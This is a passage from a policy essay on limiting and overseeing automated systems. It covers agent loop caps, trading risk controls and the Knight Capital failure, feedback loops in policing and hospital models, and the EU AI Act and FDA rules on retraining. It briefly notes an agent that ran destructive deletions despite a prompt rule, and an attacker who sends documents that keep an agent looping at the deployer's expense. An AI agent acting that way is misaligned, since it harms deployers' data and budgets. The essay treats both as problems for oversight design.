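With c = 5,000 and t = 2,000, a run of 50 steps sends 2.7 million tokens and a run of 100 steps sends 10.4 million. Doubling the step cap therefore nearly quadruples the largest possible bill. Discounts for repeated text reduce this effect, as do programs that condense the conversation, but a deployer that cares about cost should also set a dollar limit.

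Limits on nested loops multiply. A workflow limited to 10 rounds, with up to 20 steps per round and three attempts per step, can call the model up to 600 times. If nobody has capped the number of rounds, the total is unbounded despite the other two limits.

### Limits that developers left out

Most developers build agents on a framework, a software library that supplies the loop. Popular frameworks already offer limits: LangChain has a maximum number of iterations and warns that disabling this limit may cause infinite loops, while OpenAI's framework raises an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns.

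In July 2026, Hou and colleagues reported searching 6,549 agent projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for "infinite agentic loops", cycles that can keep calling a model, a tool or another agent without an effective limit. Their program reads a project's code without running it. It maps the loops, including those that the framework creates out of the programmer's sight, and checks whether a limit covers each one. The program found 340 candidates, which a language model narrowed to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

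That is only about 0.7% of the projects, but the true share is probably higher. The program supports eight frameworks and can't detect an agent that makes no progress for reasons invisible in the code. When the researchers compared its results with those of two general AI tools, they found seven cases it had missed. However, the 68 cases are loops that could run forever, and the study doesn't measure how often they do.

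The most common fault, with 17 cases, was retrying without a limit. Another 16 cases were loops of tool calls with no limit. In an NVIDIA virtual assistant, for instance, if the model returns neither a tool call nor a usable answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again, with no cap on attempts. Another 14 cases were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. In 65 of the 68 cases, the loop could run up charges for using the model.

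Some developers had set a limit in the wrong place. For example, a cap on one agent's turns doesn't limit an outer loop that keeps sending the agent back to improve its answer. In each of the six false alarms, a limit existed but was hard to find. One agent was safe only because of a default maximum of three iterations.

Hou's group recommends that frameworks apply default budgets wherever a loop can arise and warn the developer about any loop that lacks a budget. This applies the lowest-cost principle well, because a framework's maker can add the default once for thousands of projects. The system provider should still choose the size of the budget, because a sensible limit for answering customer questions may be far too low for rewriting a program.

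### A model's decision to stop is not a limit

In 26 of the 68 cases, only the model's output could end the loop. Bisheng, one of the projects, lets a model search the web and keeps calling it as long as it requests another search, adding each request to the conversation. Normally the model soon has enough information and answers the question, which ends the loop. But this exit depends entirely on the model's output, and a limit has to work whatever the model returns.

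If a model has a 10% chance of finishing at each step, it takes 10 steps on average, and about one run in 200 goes past 50 (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). This assumes the chance stays at 10%, but a persistent fault can reduce it to zero. In a project called LiteRAG, the program asks a model for a plan, and if it can't read the answer, it discards the error and asks again. If the model always formats its plan in the same unreadable way, the loop never ends. A cap of 50 attempts would stop it, whatever the cause.

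An outsider may also cause the fault on purpose. Hou and colleagues consider an attacker who can't change the code but can send the agent a document or request that keeps it running. The deployer would pay for the model calls, at almost no cost to the attacker.

An instruction in a prompt, like an exit that the model controls, is weak because nothing outside the model enforces it. PocketOS's rule against destructive commands was useful advice to the model, but it had no outside enforcement. Crane agrees, and wants the token system and the software that carries out deletions to enforce such rules.

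### Choosing the number

A step limit can also be too low. In *Your Agent Has a Genome*, Deng (2026) analysed 347 runs of DunCrew, an agent system that handled programming, web searches and documents. One rule treated runs of 12 or more steps as a danger sign. Deng switched the rule off after finding that runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% of all runs. Failed runs tended to be short.

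A hard stop at step 15 would therefore have ended about 37 successful runs for every failing one. It would have been worthwhile only if stopping a failing run did more than 37 times as much good as stopping a successful one did harm. DunCrew's rules only added a warning to the prompt, which the model could ignore, so Deng's data can't show what a hard stop would have done.

The result may not apply to other agents. Deng also examined 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, which repairs software bugs, and there the failed runs were longer, averaging 30.1 steps against 16.0 for successful ones. Deng's averages for DunCrew are also inconsistent. Deng reports an average of 8.7 steps for all 347 runs, but 22.2 before the rules came into use and 14.0 afterwards.

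A firm should therefore choose its step limit from its own logs, and put it well above the length of normal successful runs. If successful runs rarely exceed 45 steps, the system could alert somebody at 60 and stop the run at 100. A limit on irreversible actions should start low, because wrongly blocking a deletion only delays the work by a few minutes, while a wrong deletion may destroy the company's data.

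### Three levels of limits in trading

For more than a decade, financial regulators have required firms to put such limits on automated trading. An order to buy shares may pass through a trading firm's algorithm, a broker with exchange access, and the exchange itself, and each can reject it.

| Level | Main limits | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Order price and size; number of repeated executions; kill function | Its own strategy and orders |
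| Broker | Credit for each customer; duplicate or erroneous orders | All orders each customer sends through it |
| Exchange or other venue | Price bands; pauses in trading | All orders for a share on that venue |

The EU's rules for trading firms are in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6. Automatic checks must block an order before it leaves the firm if its price is too far from the market or its value or volume is too large. The firm must also limit how many messages it sends to a venue. RTS 6 has an equivalent of an AI agent's maximum number of steps. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch off the strategy until a designated staff member turns it back on.

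The trader in charge and an independent risk function must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts no later than five seconds after the event. The firm needs a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every venue. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so that it can cancel orders selectively. The firm must assess and validate its algorithms and controls every year, and senior management must approve the resulting report.

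When a client trades directly through a broker's connection, RTS 6 requires the broker to run its own checks, separate from the client's. Only the broker may change the settings on its checks, so the client can't raise its own limit when a strategy is making money.

In the United States, the broker's duties come from Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), known as the Market Access Rule. A broker with access to an exchange must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading. Its systems must reject orders that would exceed these limits, are duplicates, or have implausible prices or sizes. The final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions.

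The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains how this works. A broker may use another company's software if that company is independent of the customer, but the broker must test the software and can't just accept the vendor's assurances. The broker sets each credit limit using its business judgement and must be able to explain the number. If any electronic system handles an order, the check has to be automatic. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

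The rule also covers chains of brokers. A broker with market access may let another broker run certain regulatory checks if the other broker knows the final customer better. The first broker must assign each check by name in a written contract and review the other broker's performance. It remains ultimately responsible for these checks, and it can't transfer the financial limits this way. An AI vendor could likewise have its customer run a check while the vendor remains responsible for whether the check works.

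National Law Review describes a case in which the SEC read "exclusive" strictly. In 2011, a member of the technical staff at the parent company of Latour, a trading firm, deleted lines of Latour's order-routing code that seemed to create "operational inefficiencies". As a result, some orders no longer went to the exchanges where they legally had to go. The SEC found a breach of Rule 15c3-5 because the rule required Latour itself to control that code. A software vendor could do similar damage by removing a customer's refund ceiling in a routine update.

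Exchanges provide the last level. In the US, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down prevents trades too far from a share's recent average price. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side of that price during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Circuit breakers also halt the whole stock market when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. EU law requires trading venues to be able to halt trading after a sharp price movement, and to cancel the orders of a member whose system has malfunctioned.

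These measures can interrupt a loop that no trading firm or broker can see in full, such as two firms' algorithms reacting to each other's prices, even when nobody knows which algorithm started it. But they also stop everyone else from trading.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a year after Rule 15c3-5 took effect, a software fault cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault back nine years.

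Knight's order router split each large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter added up the shares already bought or sold, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders if it was turned on, even when the parent order was complete.

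In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

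Between 8:01 on the morning of 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These were the first warnings, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete, but the router never received this information. Unlike the booksellers' pricing rules, the router failed because it lacked a useful feedback loop.

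Knight's senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the shares were accumulating also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new shares had come from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading.

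They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse because those servers then began running Power Peg too.

Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after the market opened. By then, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It later agreed to pay the SEC a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was under 3% of the loss, so other firms probably learned more from the loss than from the penalty.

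Knight had limits, but they didn't cover the path that failed. Most of its checks for erroneous orders came before the router, where the orders were still correct. A price cap on the router's orders didn't apply because the customer orders had arrived before the market opened. The account had a $2 million position limit, but exceeding it didn't block anything. Hou and colleagues found the same mistake in agent software 14 years later.

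A working limit would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. Knight accumulated $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. If they all went through that account, they passed its limit in less than a second. An alert after five seconds, as RTS 6 now requires in the EU, would have come after about $12 million of unwanted trades, and the router would still have been running. A firm-wide block at $100 million would have stopped it in about 40 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if losses grew in proportion to the positions.

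Exchange price limits would have been a weaker substitute. The SEC found that in 75 of the 154 stocks involved, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of trading and contributed to a price move of more than 5%. A 5% band could have missed many of the others, because a firm can lose a lot of money without moving the price much.

The case also shows a weakness in exclusive control. Rule 15c3-5 protects the market well when a broker limits somebody else's algorithm. But Knight was responsible for both the faulty router and the missing limit, and no other firm had set a limit on Knight's total position.

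### What AI agents can borrow from trading

Trading supervisors haven't needed a definition of AI to apply these limits. The SEC staff's guidance covers all orders, whether a person enters or a computer generates them, so a broker must check an order from an AI agent like any other. The 2026 findings of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, don't mention AI. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes older problems. Some firms set limits at unreasonable levels, failed to cancel temporary increases or let an exchange choose their thresholds. Others relied on a vendor's controls without understanding them. Deployers of AI agents could easily make all these mistakes.

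The most useful idea for AI is that the party that profits from speed shouldn't control the limit. Brokers earn commission on trades, but they have a reason to keep the limit in place because they may have to pay for a customer's trades if the customer can't. A model developer that charges by the token, however, earns more when an agent gets stuck in a loop, and the deployer pays the bill. The deployer should therefore choose the spending limit, and the developer should have to refuse calls beyond it.

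For payments, a bank can take the broker's role. A retailer could let its refund agent pay only from an account with a daily limit of $2,000. The bank would decline any payment beyond that limit, even if the vendor's software and the agent's instructions had both failed. Railway's 48-hour delay works similarly for deletions. Both limits apply at the last point before the action takes effect, where Knight had none.

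Brokers can add up a customer's risk because every order has a price and a quantity, but agents' actions have no common unit. Deleting 48,000 temporary files may be harmless, while deleting one database can close a business. A deployer can set separate limits for money, messages and deleted records, but it can't add them up to measure the agent's total risk. An agent could stay within every limit and still do serious damage through a combination of actions.

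Shares also trade on a few venues that can pause trading for everyone at once, whereas agents act through thousands of separate websites and services, none of which can halt the rest. Large cloud companies and payment networks can partly fill the venues' role for the activity that passes through them. But if a shopping agent and a pricing agent drive each other's behaviour across several websites, there may be no equivalent of an exchange to pause them.

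Finally, a US broker must register before operating, and a regulator can inspect it, demand an annual certificate from its chief executive and remove it from the market. But a company can connect an agent to its live database without anyone else's permission. PocketOS had no equivalent of a broker's supervisor to ask why a token for web domains could delete its data. For most agents, the firms that supply payments, storage and other tools will have to enforce the limits, because the agents can't act without those services.

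## Who may recalibrate or retrain a running system

A limit can contain a faulty feedback loop, but the fault remains until somebody adjusts or retrains the model. Both usually rely on recent data, which in a closed loop the model's decisions have already affected, so retraining can make the error worse. Whoever does this work has to know how the model influenced the data as well as how to train a model, and that knowledge is often split between two firms.

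### How patrols distort a crime forecast

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers then find crime in the places they patrol, and their finds go into the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this loop with an urn of coloured balls. There are two areas, A and B, and one officer. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day has two steps:

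1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the system never detects this. A's share of the balls settles at a random value, and the odds of each value depend only on how many balls of each colour there were at the start. With one of each, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

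If the crime rates differ, even slightly, the allocation runs away. Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. B then deserves about 52% of the patrols, but the urn model eventually sends all of them to B. Write p for A's current share of patrols and λ for each area's crime rate. The expected finds are in the ratio

A : B = p × λ_A : (1 − p) × λ_B

when the ratio the police want to learn is λ_A : λ_B. Each area's finds depend on its share of patrols, so an area that gains patrols also gains records, which bring it more patrols.

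The drift can take a very long time, though. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B's share would take roughly 370 years of daily patrols to rise from 50% to 60%. The drift is faster when officers find more crimes per day, when the areas differ more, and when old records drop out so that new ones count for more. Ensign's group simulated such a case using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Those estimates justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the area with the most recorded incidents and the rest to the area with the second most. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first area's share converged on 100%.

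Crime reports from residents reduce the bias because they don't depend on where the police are, but they don't remove it. If these reports and crimes found by police have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%.

### Reweighting the records

The repair is to draw a second ball after each find and add the new ball only if the second one has the other colour. A then gains a ball with probability p × λ_A × (1 − p), and B with probability (1 − p) × λ_B × p. Both probabilities contain the factor p(1 − p), so finds enter the urn in the ratio λ_A : λ_B.

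For example, suppose areas A and B both have a 10% crime rate and A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps a tenth of A's records and nine tenths of B's, which leaves nine of each and discards 82 of the 100. A less wasteful version keeps every record but divides each area's count by its share of patrols, giving 90 / 0.9 = 100 for A and 10 / 0.1 = 100 for B. Neither version works for an area with no patrols, because it has no records to adjust.

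Ensign and colleagues also tried the repair on PredPol, a commercial policing program, in 300 simulated years. The program retrained daily on the previous 180 days of records. Without the repair, its allocations varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the right shares. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the right shares. The repair assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search people more often in one area, the records stay biased.

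The repair changes only the data, so a police department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. The vendor would need the department's patrol records to apply it. If a contract leaves retraining to the vendor but gives it crime records without patrol records, the vendor can't retrain the system properly.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Some loops do correct themselves if the firm keeps retraining. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proved a condition under which this happens. They assume that the firm repeatedly trains the best model for the data that the previous model produced. The models converge to a stable one if

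ε < γ / β

- **ε (sensitivity)** is how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. It is zero if the model doesn't affect the data at all.
- **β (smoothness)** limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. If β is large, a small shift in the data can have a large effect on training.
- **γ (strong convexity)** is the least curvature of the loss. A loss with high curvature is like a steep bowl, where the lowest point barely moves if somebody nudges the bowl. In a shallow bowl, the same nudge moves it a long way.

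The quantity εβ/γ is an upper bound on the loop gain, so the condition keeps the gain below 1.

A bank's credit model, rescaled from an example in the paper's appendix, can illustrate both sides of the line. Suppose 4% of borrowers would default in any case, and the higher interest charged because of a predicted default rate raises the actual rate by ε times the prediction. If the model minimises squared error, β equals γ and the dividing line is ε = 1.

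| Model | Predicted default rate, ε = 0.5 | Predicted default rate, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| After 1 retraining | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| After 2 | 7.0% | 14.6% |
| After 3 | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| After 4 | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Eventually | 8% | Keeps rising until something else stops it |

With ε = 0.5, the bank ends up with a perfectly accurate model and twice as many defaults as it would otherwise have had. The theorem guarantees that retraining will settle, but not that borrowers will be better off.

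Once the model is in use, the bank can estimate the gain from three successive versions by dividing the second change in the predicted rate by the first. The gain is (7 − 6) / (6 − 4) = 0.5 in the left column and (14.6 − 8.8) / (8.8 − 4) = 1.2 in the right. The bank would see the warning after two retrainings, while the predicted rate was still under 15%. A recession could produce the same pattern, so the bank should also check whether defaults rose among borrowers whose interest rate hadn't changed.

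If the gain is too high, the developer can increase the curvature by adding a penalty that holds predictions down. If the penalty cuts each new prediction by a third, the gain in the right column falls to 0.8 and predictions settle at 13.3%. But actual defaults would then be 20%, so the model would be stable but its predictions would be a third too low.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the gain also shrinks in proportion to the share of the data that doesn't react to the model. If a quarter of the borrowers in the right column didn't react to interest rates, the gain would fall from 1.2 to 0.9. Retraining would then settle, but at a default rate of 40%.

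The condition is stricter than some real systems need. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulations, which updated the model in small steps, none of the sensitivities they tried met the corresponding condition, but the model still settled at the lower ones. For other systems, the condition may offer no reassurance. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the guarantee disappears if any of the three assumptions fails. One of them is that the loss is convex, which is generally not true of large neural networks.

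### Retraining in intensive care

A medical model can lose accuracy because its warnings help clinicians prevent the deaths it predicts. Suppose a hospital's model flags 400 intensive-care patients a quarter, each with a predicted risk of death of at least 20%. It predicts 120 deaths among them, and 75 occur. A statistician who saw only these two numbers would conclude that the model overestimates risk and would multiply every score by 0.625.

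But suppose the alerts brought a response team to 300 of the 400 patients, and the team halved their risk from 30% to 15%. Then 45 of those 300 patients died, along with 30 of the 100 the team didn't reach, and the model was right about patients' risk without the team.

After the correction, only patients who would previously have scored 32% or more would still trigger an alert. If there are 120 of them, with an average risk of 42%, about 25 would die despite treatment. Without treatment, about 70 of the other 280 would die. Deaths would rise from 75 to 95 a quarter. In the next quarter's data, the scores would look too low, and another correction would raise them again. Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

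Akhil Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated such effects with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. (This is not the Vaid who studied cheating among AI agents.) They varied how often doctors followed the models' advice and how well the treatment worked. In the first two scenarios, they held the threshold at the level where the model caught 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it left unflagged.

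| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital retrains a mortality model once after using it | Model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Hospital trains a new mortality model after using a kidney-injury model | New model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The second scenario matters most for dividing the duties. The vendor of the mortality model may do everything right and still get a worse model because another vendor's product has changed which patients die, and only the hospital knows that it used both products.

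These are simulations of fairly simple models, and hospitals rarely know in advance how well a treatment will work or how often doctors will follow the advice, which partly explains the wide ranges. But Akhil Vaid's group found no updating method that worked in every case, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when a model influenced a patient's care. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals promptly set up a system to track these patients.

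More recent work suggests how to test an update. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes "silent deployment", in which a model makes predictions on real patients but staff don't see them. This shows how accurate the model is locally and how many alerts it would produce. It can't show what happens once staff act on the alerts, because the feedback loop is still open. To study those effects, the paper recommends randomised trials where feasible.

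Hospitals can't avoid the problem by never updating their models. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. International guidelines changed its definition in 2016, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. A model may also need local adjustment from the start. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, found that a commercial model for predicting kidney injury did worse on their patients than in the vendor's validation.

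### Four kinds of change

"Recalibration" covers changes that differ greatly in difficulty and risk. Moving a threshold changes which scores trigger an action. Refitting adjusts the few numbers that convert a model's raw scores into probabilities, as in the hospital's mistaken multiplication by 0.625. Retraining fits all the model's parameters again using new data. Replacement swaps in a different model, such as a newer language model under the same product.

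| Change | Data needed | Who usually has the skill | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a threshold | Local alerts, outcomes and staffing | Deployer | Deployer, within a range the provider has tested |
| Refitting | Local outcomes, and which cases the model influenced | Provider, or a deployer with its own statisticians | Provider, at the deployer's request |
| Retraining | The same records from many deployers | Provider | Provider, under a plan the deployers have seen |
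| Replacement | Results on local cases; a list of connected systems | Provider, with the model developer | Provider, but the deployer may postpone it |

The deployer should control the threshold because it knows how many alerts its staff can answer and how much harm a missed case does. The threshold is also part of the feedback loop, because it determines who gets treated and therefore what the next dataset contains, so the deployer should tell the provider about each change.

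Responsibility for refitting is the hardest to assign. Refitting requires little computing, so a deployer may well attempt it alone, and the intensive-care example shows how an easy calculation can kill people. The deployer has the treatment records that would reveal the mistake, but the provider is more likely to know that those records are needed. Requiring the provider's approval forces somebody to ask for them.

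The deployer's right to postpone a replacement matters because an update that improves one system can harm another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to advise on anaesthesia, and system C uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds. When A's vendor releases an update that is more accurate for elderly patients, C performs worse, even though nobody has changed it.

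Suppose C gives tighter alarm thresholds to patients whose estimated risk is above 20%, and the update lowers the estimate for 100 patients from 22% to 17%. Those patients now get looser alarms, although their health hasn't changed. A's vendor may not know that C exists, and C's vendor may not know about the update. The hospital connected the systems, so it should keep the list of connections and test C and D before A's update goes live.

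### What the EU AI Act says about retraining

The AI Act deals with feedback loops most directly in Article 15(4). If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its developer, as the provider, must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The provider must also address any such loops with suitable mitigation measures, such as reweighting the records for a policing model.

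The provision doesn't fit every loop described here. The intensive-care model's outputs were accurate, and the problem arose because doctors acted on them, so it is debatable whether those outputs count as "biased". It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if engineers retrain it by hand twice a year. And a hospital's kidney model can spoil the data for a later mortality model without learning anything after release.

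Other articles determine who may make a change. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before release. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. Schnurr reports that, according to the Commission's general guide to product rules, a firm need not repeat tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect.

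Article 43(4) exempts changes to a learning system from a new assessment if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a provider could plan to retrain a credit model every month on the same kinds of data, and to release each new version only if its error rate stays below 5% for every age group. Monthly versions that meet this condition would not need a new assessment. A version that began to use applicants' social media posts would fall outside the plan.

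Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, applies when someone other than the provider changes the system. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, technical documentation, a quality management system and registration. The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still supply documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

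Schnurr shows how unclear the line is with the example of a retailer that screens job applicants using a vendor's system. The retailer might retrain it on the last twelve months of applications or lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page, or the vendor might replace the underlying model. Each change could alter the risks, and whether it is substantial depends largely on what the first assessment covered. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this. The think tank behind Schnurr's paper received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition of a substantial change, but the examples show real gaps in the text.

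### Does this discourage useful local correction?

Article 25 gives a deployer a reason not to fix a flawed system. Suppose a hospital could save €50,000 a year by refitting a model to its own patients, but would then have to spend €200,000 a year on meeting a provider's duties. It would keep the flawed model, or stop using it if the flaw became a risk to patients. Refitting the model would also make the hospital, instead of the original vendor, legally responsible for its version.

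Some of this discouragement is useful. The intensive-care refit was a local correction made in good faith, but it would have caused about 20 more deaths a quarter. A duty to document the data and test the result might have revealed the mistake. However, the Act's wording may treat harmful and helpful changes alike, because a correction that improves accuracy also "affects" compliance in the ordinary sense of the word.

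The Commission could resolve much of this by following its general guide to product rules. Under that guide, a modification is substantial only if, among other conditions, it changes the nature of the hazard or increases the level of risk. A refit that demonstrably lowers the risk would then not make a hospital a provider. The hospital would still need evidence that accounts for the effects of treatment, because without it the hospital could repeat the same mistake and wrongly count the refit as an improvement.

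Providers can also solve the problem themselves by having the first assessment cover a range of local adjustments. If 40 hospitals need a refit and the provider can assess a permitted range once for €200,000, the cost is €5,000 per hospital. Schnurr points out that this choice is strategic, because a narrow first assessment is cheaper for the provider and leaves later reassessments to others. A hospital should therefore ask which adjustments the assessment covers before it buys the system.

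The deterrent probably affects few deployers now. The law blog Data Protection Report (2026) notes that customers generally can't make a substantial modification to an off-the-shelf tool with a specific function. The deterrent matters most to hospitals and banks with their own data scientists, which are also the deployers best able to correct a model.

### Change control plans for medical devices

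The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way of approving changes in advance. A manufacturer of an AI medical device can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

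The plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises. For the intensive-care model, they might look like this:

| Part | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planned modifications | What the manufacturer may change | Retrain twice a year on new admissions, with the same inputs and purpose |
| Method | How it will develop, validate and release each change | Account for treatment that followed an alert; require 90% sensitivity at every test hospital |
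| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how to reduce the risks | More false alarms could delay care for other patients; run silently for two weeks first |

Only the manufacturer may act under the plan. A hospital that retrained the model itself couldn't rely on the manufacturer's authorisation. However, a plan may provide for versions adapted to a particular hospital as well as updates for every customer. The manufacturer would then refit the model for that hospital, or supply a tool that keeps the hospital's adjustments within authorised bounds.

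Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, which require a new application for a significant change to a device. For example, if the FDA had authorised the intensive-care model only for adults, using it for children would need a new review. If a planned update fails its own tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The guidance also covers labelling and quality-system duties (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

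Under both the FDA's plan and Article 43(4), a firm should describe its changes before it makes them. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan, whereas under the AI Act the provider of a credit or hiring system normally carries out its own conformity assessment. A provider could therefore approve its own vague plan, and an authority might not look at it until something went wrong. The FDA's three headings would be a sensible template for these providers too.

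Neither system deals well with connected products. In Schnurr's hospital, the plan for system A covers the update, and the update works as planned. The harm occurs in system C, which has a different vendor and plan. A good plan for A would at least require its vendor to tell hospitals how the distribution of scores will change, so that they can check whatever uses those scores.

### A change record for a hospital risk model

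A change record keeps the evidence and the authority for a change in one place, so that whoever retrains the model later can tell how the data were produced. For example, the intensive-care model flags 400 patients, but its response team can treat only 300, and which patients it reaches depends mostly on how busy it is at the time. If the hospital raises the alert threshold from 20% to 24%, the number of alerts falls to 310, and the patients who go without the team are mostly those at lowest risk. If treatment halves the risk at every level, about 72 of the original 400 patients will die instead of 75.

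A difference of three deaths a quarter is too small to detect in the hospital's totals, so the record must include other grounds for undoing the change. The hospital should also be cautious when comparing treated and untreated patients, because the team may miss more patients at night, when other care is also more limited, and because 30 deaths among 100 patients is compatible with a true death rate of about 21% to 40%.

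| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Change | Alert threshold from 20% to 24%; model unchanged |
| Reason | Team reached 300 of 400 flagged patients last quarter |
| Data | 400 alerts, 75 deaths, and the team's log of whom it treated |
| Model's influence on the data | 15% of treated patients died and 30% of untreated ones; average prediction was 30% |
| Expected result | 310 alerts and about 72 deaths among the same 400 patients |
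| Rejected option | Multiply all scores by 0.625: about 95 deaths |
| Better option, awaiting funds | Enough staff to treat all 400: about 60 deaths |
| Authority | Vendor's assessment and instructions allow thresholds from 15% to 30% |
| Approved by | Head of intensive care, after a check by the hospital's statistician |
| Informed beforehand | Vendor; managers of the ward-alarm and bed-allocation systems |
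| Test before launch | Replay last quarter's scores and review every alert that would disappear |
| Undo if | Team misses more than 10% of alerts in a month, or 28 of the roughly 90 patients scoring 20–24% die in a quarter (about 20 expected) |
| Who can undo it | Senior doctor on duty, by restoring the 20% threshold |
| Condition for later retraining | Vendor must receive the treatment log and the date of this change with the outcome data |

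## Who may stop a system, and how it is restarted

A correction can take weeks to prepare and test, so a system that is doing serious harm usually has to stop first. Pressing a stop button is easy, but somebody must have the authority to press it, recognise when to do so, and deal with whatever keeps running afterwards.

Perez found binding rules about stopping in only seven of forty AI governance instruments. Perez also studied how older industries stop dangerous machines, and compares them by asking what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. The last question is separate because the person who notices a danger is often not the person in charge. For example, a train passenger may smell smoke that the driver doesn't know about.

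| System | What it is possible to stop | Who may stop it | Evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once | Anyone present | A hazard in plain view | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The process, in a set order | Qualified operators; regulators and courts | Readings beyond a set threshold | Trained staff and officials |
| Railway | One train, with effects on others nearby | Crew, signallers and controllers; passengers can raise an alarm | Rulebook conditions for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
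| AI agent | One part at a time | Several firms, each for its own part | Mostly each firm's own judgement | Split among developer, deployer and user |

### Escalators, refineries and trains

Anyone may stop an escalator, but people don't always do it. Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without touching the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to show whether the campaign made the difference, but the first shows that people may not use a stop button even when it is marked and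 within reach.

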